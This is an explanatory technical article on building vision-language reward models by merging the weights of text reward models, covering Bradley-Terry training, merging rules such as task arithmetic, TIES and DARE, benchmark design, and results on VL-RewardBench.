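# Building vision-language reward models from the weights of text reward models

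## Reward models, vision-language models and the shortage of image preferences

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a score for how good the answer is. Developers use these scores to train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual method, people compare a sample of answers, the reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developer adjusts the language model so that its answers earn higher scores. The reward model scores answers in place of human graders, who could not read all the answers a training run produces.

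Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, need reward models too, but comparisons of answers about images are much scarcer than comparisons of plain text. Most vision-language models contain an ordinary language model, so researchers have tried to make up for this shortage by reusing the weights (the learned numbers) of a text reward model.

### How comparisons become scores

A preference pair consists of a prompt, an answer that an annotator preferred and one that the annotator rejected. The prompt may be a question alone or a question with an image. *RoVRM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that reports a pitaya, a similar-looking fruit, in a photograph of mangosteens. A useful pair would contrast that answer with one that names the mangosteens.

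A pair records which answer won but not by how much, so the training method has to supply a scale. Nearly all reward models take it from the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. Write $r(x, y)$ for the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $y_w$ for the preferred answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one. The probability that an annotator prefers $y_w$ is then

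$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

and training minimizes the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

averaged over all pairs.

Suppose the model gives the mangosteen answer 2.0 and the pitaya answer 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and $\sigma(1.5)$ is about 0.82, so the predicted probability that an annotator prefers the mangosteen answer is 82%. If the annotator did prefer it, the loss is 0.20. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 18%, the loss would be 1.70, and the correction to the weights would be about four and a half times as strong.

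The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding ten to both changes nothing. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* that such a shift may even vary from prompt to prompt, so a score of 0.8 has no fixed meaning. A reward model can rank answers to the same question, but its raw scores for answers to different questions are not comparable.

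### Scoring models and generative models

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Its transformer layers turn each token into a long list of numbers, the hidden state, and a final layer converts the last hidden state into a score for every possible next token. To make a reward model, a developer replaces that final layer with a reward head, which converts the same hidden state into one number.

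The reward head is a tiny part of a reward model. *MOSS-VL Technical Report* (OpenMOSS Team, 2026) describes a recent vision-language model whose language backbone has hidden states of 4,096 numbers and a vocabulary of 151,936 entries. A layer that predicts words therefore needs about 622 million weights, while a linear reward head would need 4,096. Such a small head can only use what the backbone has already computed, so attempts to transfer preferences concentrate on the backbone.

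The design of the head still affects accuracy. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *BaseReward*, compared several designs on the same data. A head with two layers and a nonlinear step between them reached 76.5% overall accuracy on VL-RewardBench, a test set of image questions, against 71.2% for a single linear layer. Heads with three or more layers did worse than the two-layer head. Li, Fan and colleagues froze the whole backbone and found that a linear head did better with input from an intermediate layer than from the last one, by 5.8 points in one of their models.

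Generative reward models keep the word-prediction layer. They read a prompt $x$ and two answers, $y_a$ and $y_b$, and write a verdict, such as "A" or "B". *MSRL* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) gives the basic training loss as $-\log \pi(l \mid p, x, y_a, y_b)$, where $p$ is an instruction describing the task, $l$ is the label the annotator chose and $\pi$ is the probability the model gives to that label. Newer versions write out their reasoning first and put the verdict in a marked field at the end.

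A reader can inspect that reasoning, which a bare score does not provide. But a generative model can need much more computation. To rank eight answers, a scoring model runs eight times. A generative model that compares two answers at a time needs 28 comparisons to cover every pair, or 56 if the developer also swaps the order to cancel any bias towards the answer shown first. Neither type is more accurate on every task. When Zhang, Yang and colleagues trained both on the same preference data, the generative model was clearly better on coding and social bias, while the scoring model was generally as good or better on everyday visual questions and on hallucination, the description of things that are not in the image.

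### How a language model takes in an image

A vision-language model has three parts. The image encoder cuts the image into patches and turns each patch into a vector. The connector, usually a small network, converts these vectors to the width the language backbone takes as input. The language backbone then produces the answer. Developers join the image vectors to the backbone in two common ways.

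The design that *Vision Inference Former* (2026) treats as prevalent puts the converted image vectors into the input sequence next to the word vectors. Every layer of the backbone then processes both, and the backbone needs no new layers. The other design keeps image vectors out of the sequence and adds cross-attention layers to the backbone. In such a layer, each text position forms a query, compares it with a key for every image vector, and takes in a weighted average of the corresponding values. Among the models in *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025), LLaVA-OneVision and InternVL3 put image tokens in the prompt, and Llama 3.2 uses cross-attention.

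MOSS-VL adds 12 cross-attention layers to the 36 layers of the language model Qwen3-8B, one at every fourth position. The new layers add 2.3 billion weights to a backbone of about 8.2 billion. Each new layer's output passes through a gate that starts at zero, so at the start of training the model computes exactly what the original language model did.

The choice of design matters for reusing weights because it affects how much training changes the backbone. *What matters when building vision-language models?* (2024) directly compares two designs. Cross-attention performed better when the pre-trained parts were frozen. When those parts could adapt, the design with image tokens in the sequence gained 12.9 points and overtook cross-attention, which gained 0.6. Developers who feed image tokens into the backbone therefore have a strong reason to retrain it, which moves its weights away from those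 of the original language model.

With cross-attention, developers can keep the language backbone frozen, as Meta did for Llama 3. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's engineers trained the image layers on the pre-trained language model, then replaced that model's weights with those of the instruction-tuned version, which they kept frozen. They built their vision-language reward model in a similar way, with frozen self-attention layers from a text reward model and trainable image layers from the vision-language model. Meta has therefore already transferred text preferences through weights in a production system. Some teams that use cross-attention still train the backbone, as the MOSS-VL team did when it trained the full model in every stage after the first.

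### How scarce image preferences are

In 2024 Wang, Gan and colleagues used one large open preference dataset for text and one for images. The text dataset, UltraFeedback, has 64,000 instructions with four answers each, which yields more than 340,000 pairs. The image dataset, RLAIF-V, has about 83,000 pairs, roughly a quarter as many, and they knew of no larger open preference dataset in computer vision. AI models labelled both datasets, so the "human preferences" in this literature are often the judgments of AI models.

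Text and image preference datasets have both grown since, but text has grown much faster. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) assembled 40 million text pairs and kept 26 million after curation. *Learning What Matters* (2026) pools seven widely used image datasets into about 414,000 samples, or 321,000 after filtering. *DT2IT-MRM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reached 929,000 by cleaning five open datasets and adding 470,000 new pairs. MMPR, the largest image dataset in the BaseReward comparison, has 2 million. Skywork-Reward-V2's curated text set is therefore about 13 times the size of MMPR and 28 times the size of the DT2IT-MRM set.

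The quality of existing image preference data is also a problem. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues argue that in some datasets the preferred answers tend to come from stronger models, so a reward model can learn to recognize a writing style and ignore the picture. In other datasets, a commercial model chose the preferred answer without a reference answer, so its labels are unreliable on questions it could not solve itself.

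The shortage of image preferences may be less fundamental than it looks. Li, Fan and colleagues produced 22,000 preference pairs in ten seconds on one processor core by changing a single fact in each of many web captions (a red fence becomes a blue one) and treating the original as the preferred answer. A linear head on a frozen backbone learned more from these pairs than from the same number of RLAIF-V pairs. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues are more critical of injected errors, and argue that reward models learn the patterns of the editing and generalize poorly. Edited captions also cover only factual accuracy, so they don't show which of two correct answers a person would find more helpful. Text preference data contain many judgments of that kind.

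### Best-of-N sampling and the two main test sets

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N sampling, which doesn't change any weights. The language model generates N answers to a question, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. Best-of-N sampling is a practical test of reward models because it can only help if at least one of the answers is good and the reward model can identify it.

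Most comparisons, however, use fixed sets of preference pairs and count how often the reward model ranks the preferred answer first, which random guessing would do 50% of the time. *VL-RewardBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024), one of the two standard sets, has 1,250 pairs divided into general instructions, hallucination and reasoning. Its scores should be interpreted with care, because many respectable models score below 50%.

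The cause is how the researchers chose the pairs. For the general and hallucination categories, they started from five existing preference datasets and had four small vision-language models judge each pair three times, with the order of the answers shuffled. They kept the 3,785 pairs for which each model's majority vote was wrong. Human checkers then removed bad labels and ambiguous cases, which left 932. For the reasoning category, the researchers had commercial models answer questions from two existing tests, matched answers of similar length, let GPT-4o draft the labels and checked them by hand. This gave 318 pairs, which they did not filter for questions that small models fail.

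| | Pairs | Kept only if small models failed | Qwen2-VL-7B | Llama-3.2-11B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 183 | yes | 31.6 | 33.3 | 49.1 |
| Hallucination | 749 | yes | 19.1 | 38.4 | 67.6 |
| Reasoning | 318 | no | 51.1 | 56.6 | 70.5 |
| Overall accuracy | 1,250 | | 28.3 | 42.9 | 65.8 |
| Macro average | | | 33.9 | 42.8 | 62.4 |

Qwen2-VL-7B was one of the four filtering models, and it does worst where the filter was applied. Of the 16 models in the original evaluation, 11 had an overall accuracy below 50%, yet all 16 were above 50% on reasoning. When Li, Wei and colleagues drew pairs at random from the same mix of tasks, scores rose sharply, and Gemini models passed 95%. A score of 43% on VL-RewardBench therefore means that a model makes many of the same mistakes as the small filtering models, not that it ranks ordinary answers worse than chance.

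The table also shows why papers report two averages. Hallucination makes up 60% of the pairs and dominates overall accuracy, while the macro average weights the three categories equally. RLAIF-V is one of the five source datasets, so a reward model trained on it has an advantage on the hallucination pairs unless its developers remove the overlap.

*Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) contains 5,211 pairs of answers in six areas: general correctness, general preference, knowledge, reasoning, safety and short visual questions. For knowledge and mathematics, the researchers sampled ten answers from one model and paired a right answer with a wrong one, so that style would not reveal which was right. They paid experts to discard answers that reached the right result by faulty reasoning. For short visual questions, they paired the known answer with a made-up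 wrong one. They did not select for the failures of particular models, and most models they tested scored above 50%, with the best at 72% in early 2025. The released version has 4,711 pairs, which is 500 fewer, the same number that the researchers drew from a collection of hateful memes.

Whether accuracy on such pairs predicts usefulness is less certain. Li, Wei and colleagues had six generative judges pick the best of eight answers to college-level questions and found that the gain in accuracy had a correlation above 0.9 with the judges' VL-RewardBench scores. With GPT-4o as the judge, one small model's accuracy rose from 35.7% to 52.5%. Li, Fan and colleagues, who worked with scoring heads, found that benchmark rank did not predict best-of-N rank. Perhaps the benchmark can separate strong judges from weak ones but cannot rank close variants of one design. Best-of-N results would therefore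 strengthen a claim that transferred text preferences help.

Developers can build a vision-language reward model in three ways despite the shortage of image preferences. Merging combines the weights of a text reward model and a vision-language model by arithmetic, without further training. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this method in *Transferring Textual Preferences to Vision-Language Understanding through Model Merging*. Text-preference initialization, used by RoVRM, trains a model on text preference pairs and then on image preference pairs. Direct training, used by DT2IT-MRM, adds a new reward head to an ordinary vision-language model and trains it on image preference pairs from the start.

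## How a text reward model is merged into a vision-language model

To merge a text reward model with a vision-language model, a developer copies the parts that only one of them has and combines the parts that both have. Li, Lin and colleagues merged Meta's vision-language model Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct with each of two open text reward models, Tulu-2.5-RM and Tulu-3-RM. All three descend from the same pre-trained language model, Llama-3.1-8B.

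### The parts of the merged model

| Part | In the vision-language model | In the text reward model | Source for the merged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image encoder | yes | no | vision-language model |
| Connector | yes | no | vision-language model |
| Token embeddings | yes | yes | both, token by token |
| Transformer layers | yes | yes | both, weight by weight |
| Word-prediction layer | yes | no | none |
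| Reward head | no | yes | text reward model |

Llama 3.2 takes in images through cross-attention layers, which Li, Lin and colleagues count as part of the connector. These layers go into the merged model unchanged. The text reward model has no corresponding layers, so the merge has to skip them when pairing the two models' transformer layers. For example, the fifth layer of the text reward model is paired with the fifth layer of Llama 3.2, not counting cross-attention layers.

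The finished model works like any other scoring reward model. The word-prediction layer is gone, so it can't write anything, including a justification of its score.

Llama 3.2 suits this construction well because Meta froze the language backbone while training the image layers. Its backbone is that of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a text-only chat model that differs from the ancestor only through instruction tuning. The arithmetic on the transformer layers therefore mixes a chat model with a text reward model and changes no weights that were trained on images. Merging copies the image encoder and the connector, which contain the model's visual ability, without changing them. In a vision-language model with a backbone trained on images, the same arithmetic would also alter weights that the visual ability depends on.

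The copied image layers have to work with a backbone they were not trained with. A cross-attention layer computes its queries from the text's hidden states, which merging changes. There is some reason to think the layers work despite this change, because Meta itself replaced the pre-trained backbone with the instruction-tuned one, a similar substitution between closely related models.

### Why the models need a shared ancestor

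Averaging the weights of two arbitrary neural networks normally produces a useless network, even if both have the same architecture and do the same job well. This happens because the order of units within a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two units in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the weight matrices but not what the network computes.

A network with two inputs and two hidden units can show the problem. The inputs measure how red and how round a fruit is. In network A, hidden unit 1 passes on redness, unit 2 passes on roundness, and the output is 3 times unit 1 minus 2 times unit 2. Network B swaps the units, so unit 1 passes on roundness, unit 2 passes on redness, and the output is −2 times unit 1 plus 3 times unit 2. Both networks output 3 for a red fruit that is not round and −2 for a round fruit that is not red.

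When the weights are averaged, each hidden unit computes half the redness plus half the roundness, and each output weight is 0.5, the average of 3 and −2. The averaged network gives both fruits 0.5, so it can't tell them apart, although both original networks did so perfectly. A layer of ten units has more than 3.6 million possible orderings, so two networks that start from different random weights have practically no chance of ending up with the same one.

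Fine-tuning avoids the problem because it starts from weights that already have an order. The unit that responds to redness in the ancestor will usually still do so in both descendants, with slightly different weights, and averaging then combines two versions of the same unit. Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues (2024), in *Arcee's MergeKit*, a description of the toolkit that Li, Lin and colleagues used, trace the simplest merging methods to a property called linear mode connectivity. Two models have it if the loss stays low along the straight line between their weights, that is, if

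$$\mathcal{L}\big((1-\alpha)\,\theta_1 + \alpha\,\theta_2\big)$$

does not rise much above its values at the two ends for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. A weighted average is a point on that line. Experiments have found this property in many models with a common pre-trained ancestor, but no theorem guarantees it for a new pair.

A shared ancestor also gives a reason for adding changes together. Write $\theta_A$ for the ancestor's weights, and $\tau_V$ and $\tau_R$ for the changes that turned it into the vision-language model and the text reward model. If both changes are small, the output $f$ of the network is approximately

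$$f(\theta_A + \tau_V + \tau_R) \approx f(\theta_A) + \nabla f(\theta_A)\cdot\tau_V + \nabla f(\theta_A)\cdot\tau_R,$$

where $\nabla f$ gives the effect on the output of a tiny change in each weight. In this approximation the effects of the two changes simply add up, as if each had happened alone. The terms it leaves out describe how the changes interact, and they grow as the models move further from the ancestor.

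Researchers have developed methods for merging networks with different starting weights, which first reorder the units so that the two networks line up. Goddard and colleagues note that an interpolated network can still suffer from variance collapse, in which its internal values differ too little from one input to another. The fruit network is an extreme case of this. They also list extensive continued pre-training among the reasons two models of the same architecture may no longer be connected by a low-loss line, so sharing an ancestor is not enough if the models have since changed too much.

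### Four rules for combining the transformer layers

Li, Lin and colleagues tried weighted averaging, task arithmetic, TIES and DARE. All four compute each weight in the merged transformer layers from the weights at the same position in the source models. Let $\theta_V$ be the weights of the vision-language model's backbone, $\theta_R$ those of the text reward model's backbone, and $\theta_A$ those of the language model from which both were fine-tuned. The task vectors are $\tau_V = \theta_V - \theta_A$ and $\tau_R = \theta_R - \theta_A$.

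Weighted averaging is the oldest rule:

$$\theta_M = \lambda\,\theta_V + (1-\lambda)\,\theta_R.$$

The developer chooses $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. At 0 the merged model has the text reward model's backbone, and at 1 it has the vision-language model's.

Task arithmetic adds both changes to the ancestor:

$$\theta_M = \theta_A + \lambda\,\tau_V + \lambda\,\tau_R.$$

The first term is essential because task vectors contain only differences, and a network made of them alone would lack everything the ancestor learned in pre-training. According to its 2024 documentation, *mergekit* combines the task vectors linearly and "adds back the base". The *Task Arithmetic* page in the manual of FusionBench, another merging library, gives the same formula for any number of models.

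Substituting $\theta_V = \theta_A + \tau_V$ and $\theta_R = \theta_A + \tau_R$ into the weighted average gives $\theta_A + \lambda\tau_V + (1-\lambda)\tau_R$, so an equal average is the same as task arithmetic with $\lambda = 0.5$. With averaging, the shares of the two changes always sum to one, so more of the reward model means less of the vision-language model. Task arithmetic doesn't have this restriction, and at $\lambda = 1$ it includes both changes in full. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2023), which introduced the rule, points out that adding one task vector at that scale gives back the fine-tuned model.

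Adding both changes in full can cause interference, which TIES tries to reduce. The name stands for "trim, elect sign and merge", and the method has three steps:

1. In each task vector, keep the fraction $d$ of entries that are largest in absolute size and set the rest to zero. The fraction $d$ is called the density.
2. At each position, add up the positive entries and the negative entries separately. The sign with the larger total wins, and TIES discards entries with the other sign.
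3. Average the entries that are left at each position, multiply by $\lambda$ and add the result to the ancestor's weight.

With two models, if the entries disagree, the vote in step 2 keeps the larger one and discards the smaller one.

DARE, short for "drop and rescale", sets each entry of a task vector to zero with probability $p$ and divides the remaining entries by the density $d = 1-p$. This rescaling keeps each entry's average over many random draws equal to its original value. A single entry can be far from that value in any one draw, but each number in a hidden state is a sum over thousands of weights, and random errors largely cancel in such a sum. DARE only prepares the task vectors, so it needs a second rule to combine them. Li, Lin and colleagues paired it with task arithmetic and with TIES.

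An example with four weights shows how the rules differ. The ancestor's weights are (1.0, −0.5, 0.2, 0.0), the vision-language task vector is (0.2, 0.1, 0, 0.3) and the reward task vector is (−0.4, 0.1, 0.4, 0.2). TIES and DARE use a density of one half, and every rule except averaging uses $\lambda = 1$.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 1.0 | −0.5 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
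| Vision-language model | 1.2 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Text reward model | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Equal averaging | 0.9 | −0.4 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| Task arithmetic | 0.8 | −0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| TIES | 0.6 | −0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| DARE with task arithmetic, one draw | 0.6 | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| DARE with TIES, same draw | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

For TIES, trimming leaves (0.2, 0, 0, 0.3) and (−0.4, 0, 0.4, 0). The signs conflict only at weight 1, where TIES keeps −0.4 because its magnitude is larger. The merged change is (−0.4, 0, 0.4, 0.3), which gives the row in the table.

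The DARE draw randomly kept the first two entries of the vision-language task vector and the first and last entries of the reward task vector. Doubling the kept entries gives (0.4, 0.2, 0, 0) and (−0.8, 0, 0, 0.4). Task arithmetic adds these to get (−0.4, 0.2, 0, 0.4). TIES drops the 0.4 at weight 1 because its sign is opposite to that of −0.8, which has the larger magnitude. Another draw would give other numbers, but the average over all draws for DARE with task arithmetic is exactly the task arithmetic row.

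The table also shows a weakness of each rule. Only the reward model changed weight 3, and averaging halves that change even though no other change conflicts with it. Both models changed weight 2 by the same 0.1, perhaps because both had learned the same thing about following instructions. Task arithmetic adds this shared change twice, which gives −0.3, a value neither model has. TIES drops it because it is small in both models. DARE dropped, by chance, the reward model's change to weight 3, which was one of that model's two largest.

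The formulas don't show which rule is best for real models, and the evidence differs from case to case. Goddard and colleagues merged Llama2-7B-Chat with Meditron-7B, a medical language model, and plain averaging matched or beat both TIES and DARE with TIES on all six of their tests. On MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, averaging reached 36.7%, TIES 32.3% and DARE with TIES 27.6%. Li, Lin and colleagues, working with reward models, mostly found that the more elaborate rules did better than averaging.

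A developer also has to choose $\lambda$ and the density. Li, Lin and colleagues tried eleven values of $\lambda$ for averaging and for task arithmetic, and twelve combinations of $\lambda$ and density for each of the other methods. They selected among the results with 400 image preference pairs from RLAIF-V, so their version of merging uses a few image preferences even though it involves no training. The computation is modest. Eleven weighted averages took about an hour and a half on ordinary processors with 128 GB of memory, and the twelve TIES merges took about six hours. Testing the candidates on the 400 pairs took another hour and a half per method on a graphics card with 24 GB.

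Default settings in merging software can change what a merging rule does. In the search by Li, Lin and colleagues, raising $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 1.0 changed the validation accuracy of TIES merges with Tulu-2.5-RM by no more than 0.3 points at any density. A likely explanation is a mergekit option that rescales the models' shares so that only their ratio matters. The documentation describes this option as the default for averaging and also lists it for TIES. If the option was on, giving each model a share of 0.5 would have produced the same merge as giving each a share of 1.0.

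### Merging the embeddings token by token

The embedding layer is a table with one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. Models trained from the same base model share most of their vocabulary, but developers often add tokens, such as one that marks where an image belongs. The two models' tables may then have different numbers of rows, so the merging software has to match rows by token.

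Li, Lin and colleagues describe three steps:

1. If the ancestor has the token, use the ancestor's row.
2. If only one of the two descendants has it, use that model's row.
3. If both have it, use the average of their rows.

Weighted averaging skips the first step because it doesn't use the ancestor model. With or without that step, if an image marker exists only in the vision-language model, its embedding row would come from that model.

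Suppose one number in the row for "fruit" is 0.50 in the ancestor, 0.54 in the vision-language model and 0.40 in the text reward model. The three steps give a merged value of 0.50, so the table loses whatever the two models learned about this token in fine-tuning. Without the first step, the merged value would be 0.47.

The software may not have done this. The package page for version 0.1.4 of Arcee's *mergekit* gives the same rules, with the ancestor's row as the default. But according to Arcee's documentation from March 2026, the rules only fill in rows that a model lacks. If a model already has a token, the software passes that model's own row to the chosen merging rule. Task arithmetic at scale 1 would then turn the three values for "fruit" into 0.50 + 0.04 − 0.10 = 0.44. The 2024 documentation instead describes merging embeddings linearly, whatever the rule for the other layers. The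 effect on the scores is probably small if fine-tuning changed the embeddings little, but anyone reproducing the merge should check their version.

### Earlier merges of text models

Over a few years, researchers developed the idea of combining fine-tuned models by arithmetic, relaxing a restriction at each step. A model soup averages the weights of several models fine-tuned for the same task with different settings, such as learning rates. Li, Lin and colleagues credit the 2022 work on soups with showing that these averages are often more accurate and robust than the individual models.

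Task arithmetic extended merging to models trained for different tasks. It treated an ability learned in fine-tuning as a vector that a developer can add to a model's weights or subtract from them. A chat vector, for example, is the difference between the weights of a chat model and those of the pre-trained model it came from. Adding this vector to another descendant of the same pre-trained model, such as one trained further in a new language, gives that model conversational ability without chat training of its own.

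*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* covered only models that gain no new parts in fine-tuning. For models with a new output layer, it suggested merging the weights they share, but left testing this to future work. Reward models belong to this second group because their reward head is new. WARM ("weight averaged reward models") avoids the problem because it merges only reward models, so every model has a reward head to average.

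*DogeRM* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2024), the direct predecessor of the vision-language merge, combines a reward model with a model that has no reward head. The four researchers, who later worked on images, wanted a reward model that could judge mathematics, because expert preference pairs for mathematics are expensive while language models fine-tuned on it are free to download. They trained a reward model from LLaMA-2-7B on UltraFeedback and merged it with MAmmoTH-7B, a mathematical model also built from LLaMA-2-7B. The merged transformer layers were a weighted average of 35% MAmmoTH and 65% reward model, and the reward head came from the reward model unchanged. They averaged the embeddings with the same weights for tokens that both models had.

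The merged model correctly ranked 85.2% of the mathematics pairs in RewardBench, a text benchmark, compared with 68.2% for the original reward model. In best-of-16 sampling on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 35.3% to 40.5%. Some other scores fell slightly, for example from 47.6% to 44.7% on difficult chat pairs. Lin and colleagues also tested whether the small set of preference pairs that a developer needs for choosing $\lambda$ would be more useful as training data instead. Fine-tuning the reward model on such a set of mathematics pairs raised its RewardBench mathematics score by only half a point.

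DogeRM is good evidence that a reward head can work on a backbone whose weights come partly from another model, but it is weaker evidence for the vision-language case. MAmmoTH contributed knowledge about text, which the reward model already processed. Li, Lin and colleagues needed the merged model to process visual information, which the text reward model had never received, and use it in scoring.

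### Why the reward head may misjudge merged hidden states

Merging changes the input to the reward head, as it does for the copied image layers. The head's weights form a vector $v$, trained on the hidden states of the text reward model, and the score is $r = v \cdot h$, where $h$ is the last hidden state. After merging, the same answer produces a different hidden state, $h + \delta$, so the score changes by $v \cdot \delta$.

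Often this does no harm, because a comparison of two answers depends only on which score is higher. Suppose the mangosteen answer scores 2.0 and the pitaya answer 0.5. If merging doubles both scores, they become 4.0 and 1.0. The order is the same, although the mangosteen answer's probability under the Bradley-Terry formula rises from 82% to 95%. But if merging lowers the first score by 1.2 and raises the second by 0.6, they become 0.8 and 1.1, and the wrong answer now has the higher score.

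In general, let $h_w$ and $h_l$ be the original hidden states for the preferred and the rejected answer, and $\delta_w$ and $\delta_l$ their shifts. The difference between the scores after merging is

$$v\cdot(h_w - h_l) + v\cdot(\delta_w - \delta_l).$$

A correct ranking turns into a wrong one only if the second term is negative and larger in magnitude than the first. A shift that is the same for both answers doesn't affect the ranking, and neither does any part of a shift that is perpendicular to $v$. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the perpendicular part can be nearly the whole shift, since a shift in a random direction typically has about one sixty-fourth of its length along $v$. The shifts from merging are not random, though, and an equation can't show how much of them lies along $v$.

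The second term is also the reason to merge. A text reward model without access to the picture cannot determine whether the fruit is a mangosteen, so some of its rankings have to change. The hope is that the image layers move the hidden state in the direction that the reward head already associates with a good answer, and that the rest of the shift is roughly the same for both answers.

The scores that Li, Lin and colleagues report for individual questions change greatly in scale, and the order of the answers changes too. In one example, with Tulu-3-RM as the reward model, the question is how many bananas are in a picture. The better answer is "at least 26", and the other is 47.

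| | Better answer | Worse answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text reward model, no image | 1.40 | 2.34 | −0.93 |
| Averaging | 1.34 | 0.51 | 0.83 |
| Task arithmetic | 5.58 | 4.90 | 0.68 |
| TIES | 7.99 | 7.55 | 0.44 |
| DARE with task arithmetic | 4.36 | 2.89 | 1.47 |
| DARE with TIES | 5.52 | 5.20 | 0.32 |

Every merged model ranks the answers correctly. TIES raised both scores by more than 5 points, but it scores the correct answer only 0.44 higher than the other. The researchers chose this example to illustrate a success, so it doesn't show how often merging corrects or causes errors.

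DogeRM offers a more systematic hint that the mismatch can matter. Lin and colleagues increased the share of the domain model from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and found that accuracy fell when the share was large. They recommend a share between 0.2 and 0.5. As the share increased, the average gap between the scores of the preferred and the rejected answers first grew and then shrank for mathematics pairs, but shrank throughout for code pairs. At a share of 1, the reward head sits on a backbone with no preference training. The head could be using information that is still there incorrectly, or the backbone could have stopped computing the features the head relies on, and the experiment can't separate these two explanations.

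The validation results for the vision-language merge don't settle the question either. With weighted averaging at $\lambda = 1$, the reward head reads the vision-language model's own backbone, and accuracy on the 400 RLAIF-V pairs was close to guessing, at 47.0% with the head from Tulu-2.5-RM and 51.3% with the one from Tulu-3-RM. But accuracy was also close to guessing at $\lambda = 0$, where the head reads the same language backbone it was trained with (49.8% and 51.5%). With 400 pairs, chance alone moves accuracy by about 2.5 points in either direction, so no effect of a mismatched head is visible in these results.

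A developer could remove much of the mismatch by training only the reward head, which has a few thousand weights, on the merged backbone. But this would require preference pairs, and merging would lose its main advantage of needing no training.

A change in the scale of the scores does not harm best-of-N sampling as long as their order is right. It matters in reinforcement learning, where the developer balances the reward against other terms, such as a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If merging triples the gaps between scores, the reward counts for three times as much against that penalty. A developer who knows the new scale can correct this by rescaling the scores. Li, Lin and colleagues did not use their merged models for reinforcement learning, which they say is sensitive to its settings and was beyond their computing budget.

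## What the merging experiment found

Li, Lin and colleagues tested their merged models on two tasks: ranking pairs of answers and choosing the best of eight. The merged models ranked between 51% and 66% of the pairs in VL-RewardBench correctly, more than the vision-language model or the text reward models alone. Most of the improvement came on pairs in which one answer describes something that isn't in the picture. The merged models did less well at choosing the best of eight answers, and several did worse than a random choice.

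### The models and the baselines

The experiment covers ten merged models, one for each combination of two text reward models and five merging rules. Both reward models have 8 billion weights, but they were trained on different preference data. Tulu-2.5-RM's data combined several public collections, including UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, a set of human judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness. Tulu-3-RM was trained on newer data that its developers produced with an improved version of the UltraFeedback method.

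Li, Lin and colleagues compared the merged models with four baselines, including random choice and the text reward model alone, without the picture. Another baseline was Llama-3.2-11B-Vision acting as a generative judge, which picks the better answer of a pair or, when there are eight candidates, rates each from 1 to 5.

The remaining baseline is captioning, the main practical alternative to merging. Llama-3.2-11B-Vision uses the question to guide its description of the picture, and the text reward model receives this description together with the question and the answer. Like merging, captioning needs no training, and it works with any two models, whether or not they share an ancestor.

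### Ranking pairs of answers

The scores on VL-RewardBench, in percent of pairs ranked correctly, were as follows.

| | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | Overall accuracy | Macro average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision as judge | 33.3 | 38.4 | 56.6 | 42.9 | 42.8 |
| **Tulu-2.5-RM** alone | 43.2 | 31.4 | 54.1 | 38.9 | 42.9 |
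| with captions | 44.8 | 37.8 | 57.2 | 43.8 | 46.6 |
| merged, averaging | 39.3 | 52.3 | 54.4 | 51.0 | 48.7 |
| merged, task arithmetic | 48.6 | 59.4 | 59.7 | 57.9 | 55.9 |
| merged, TIES | 43.7 | 58.2 | 58.5 | 56.2 | 53.5 |
| merged, DARE with task arithmetic | 49.2 | 61.7 | 61.0 | 59.7 | 57.3 |
| merged, DARE with TIES | 49.2 | 59.1 | 58.2 | 57.4 | 55.5 |
| **Tulu-3-RM** alone | 45.4 | 36.6 | 56.6 | 43.0 | 46.2 |
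| with captions | 54.1 | 40.5 | 57.2 | 46.7 | 50.6 |
| merged, averaging | 47.5 | 51.0 | 55.0 | 51.5 | 51.2 |
| merged, task arithmetic | 63.4 | 66.4 | 57.5 | 63.7 | 62.4 |
| merged, TIES | 59.0 | 74.1 | 50.9 | 66.0 | 61.4 |
| merged, DARE with task arithmetic | 63.4 | 68.9 | 58.5 | 65.4 | 63.6 |
| merged, DARE with TIES | 63.9 | 65.6 | 57.2 | 63.2 | 62.2 |

The Llama judge is a weak baseline, because it makes many of the same mistakes as the small models that filtered the benchmark. It scored seven points below the 50% expected from random guessing. Chance is therefore the more demanding comparison, and the standard error at 50% is about 1.4 points for 1,250 pairs. Plain averaging did not do detectably better than chance with either reward model. The other eight merges scored between 56.2% and 66.0%, which is far too high to be luck.

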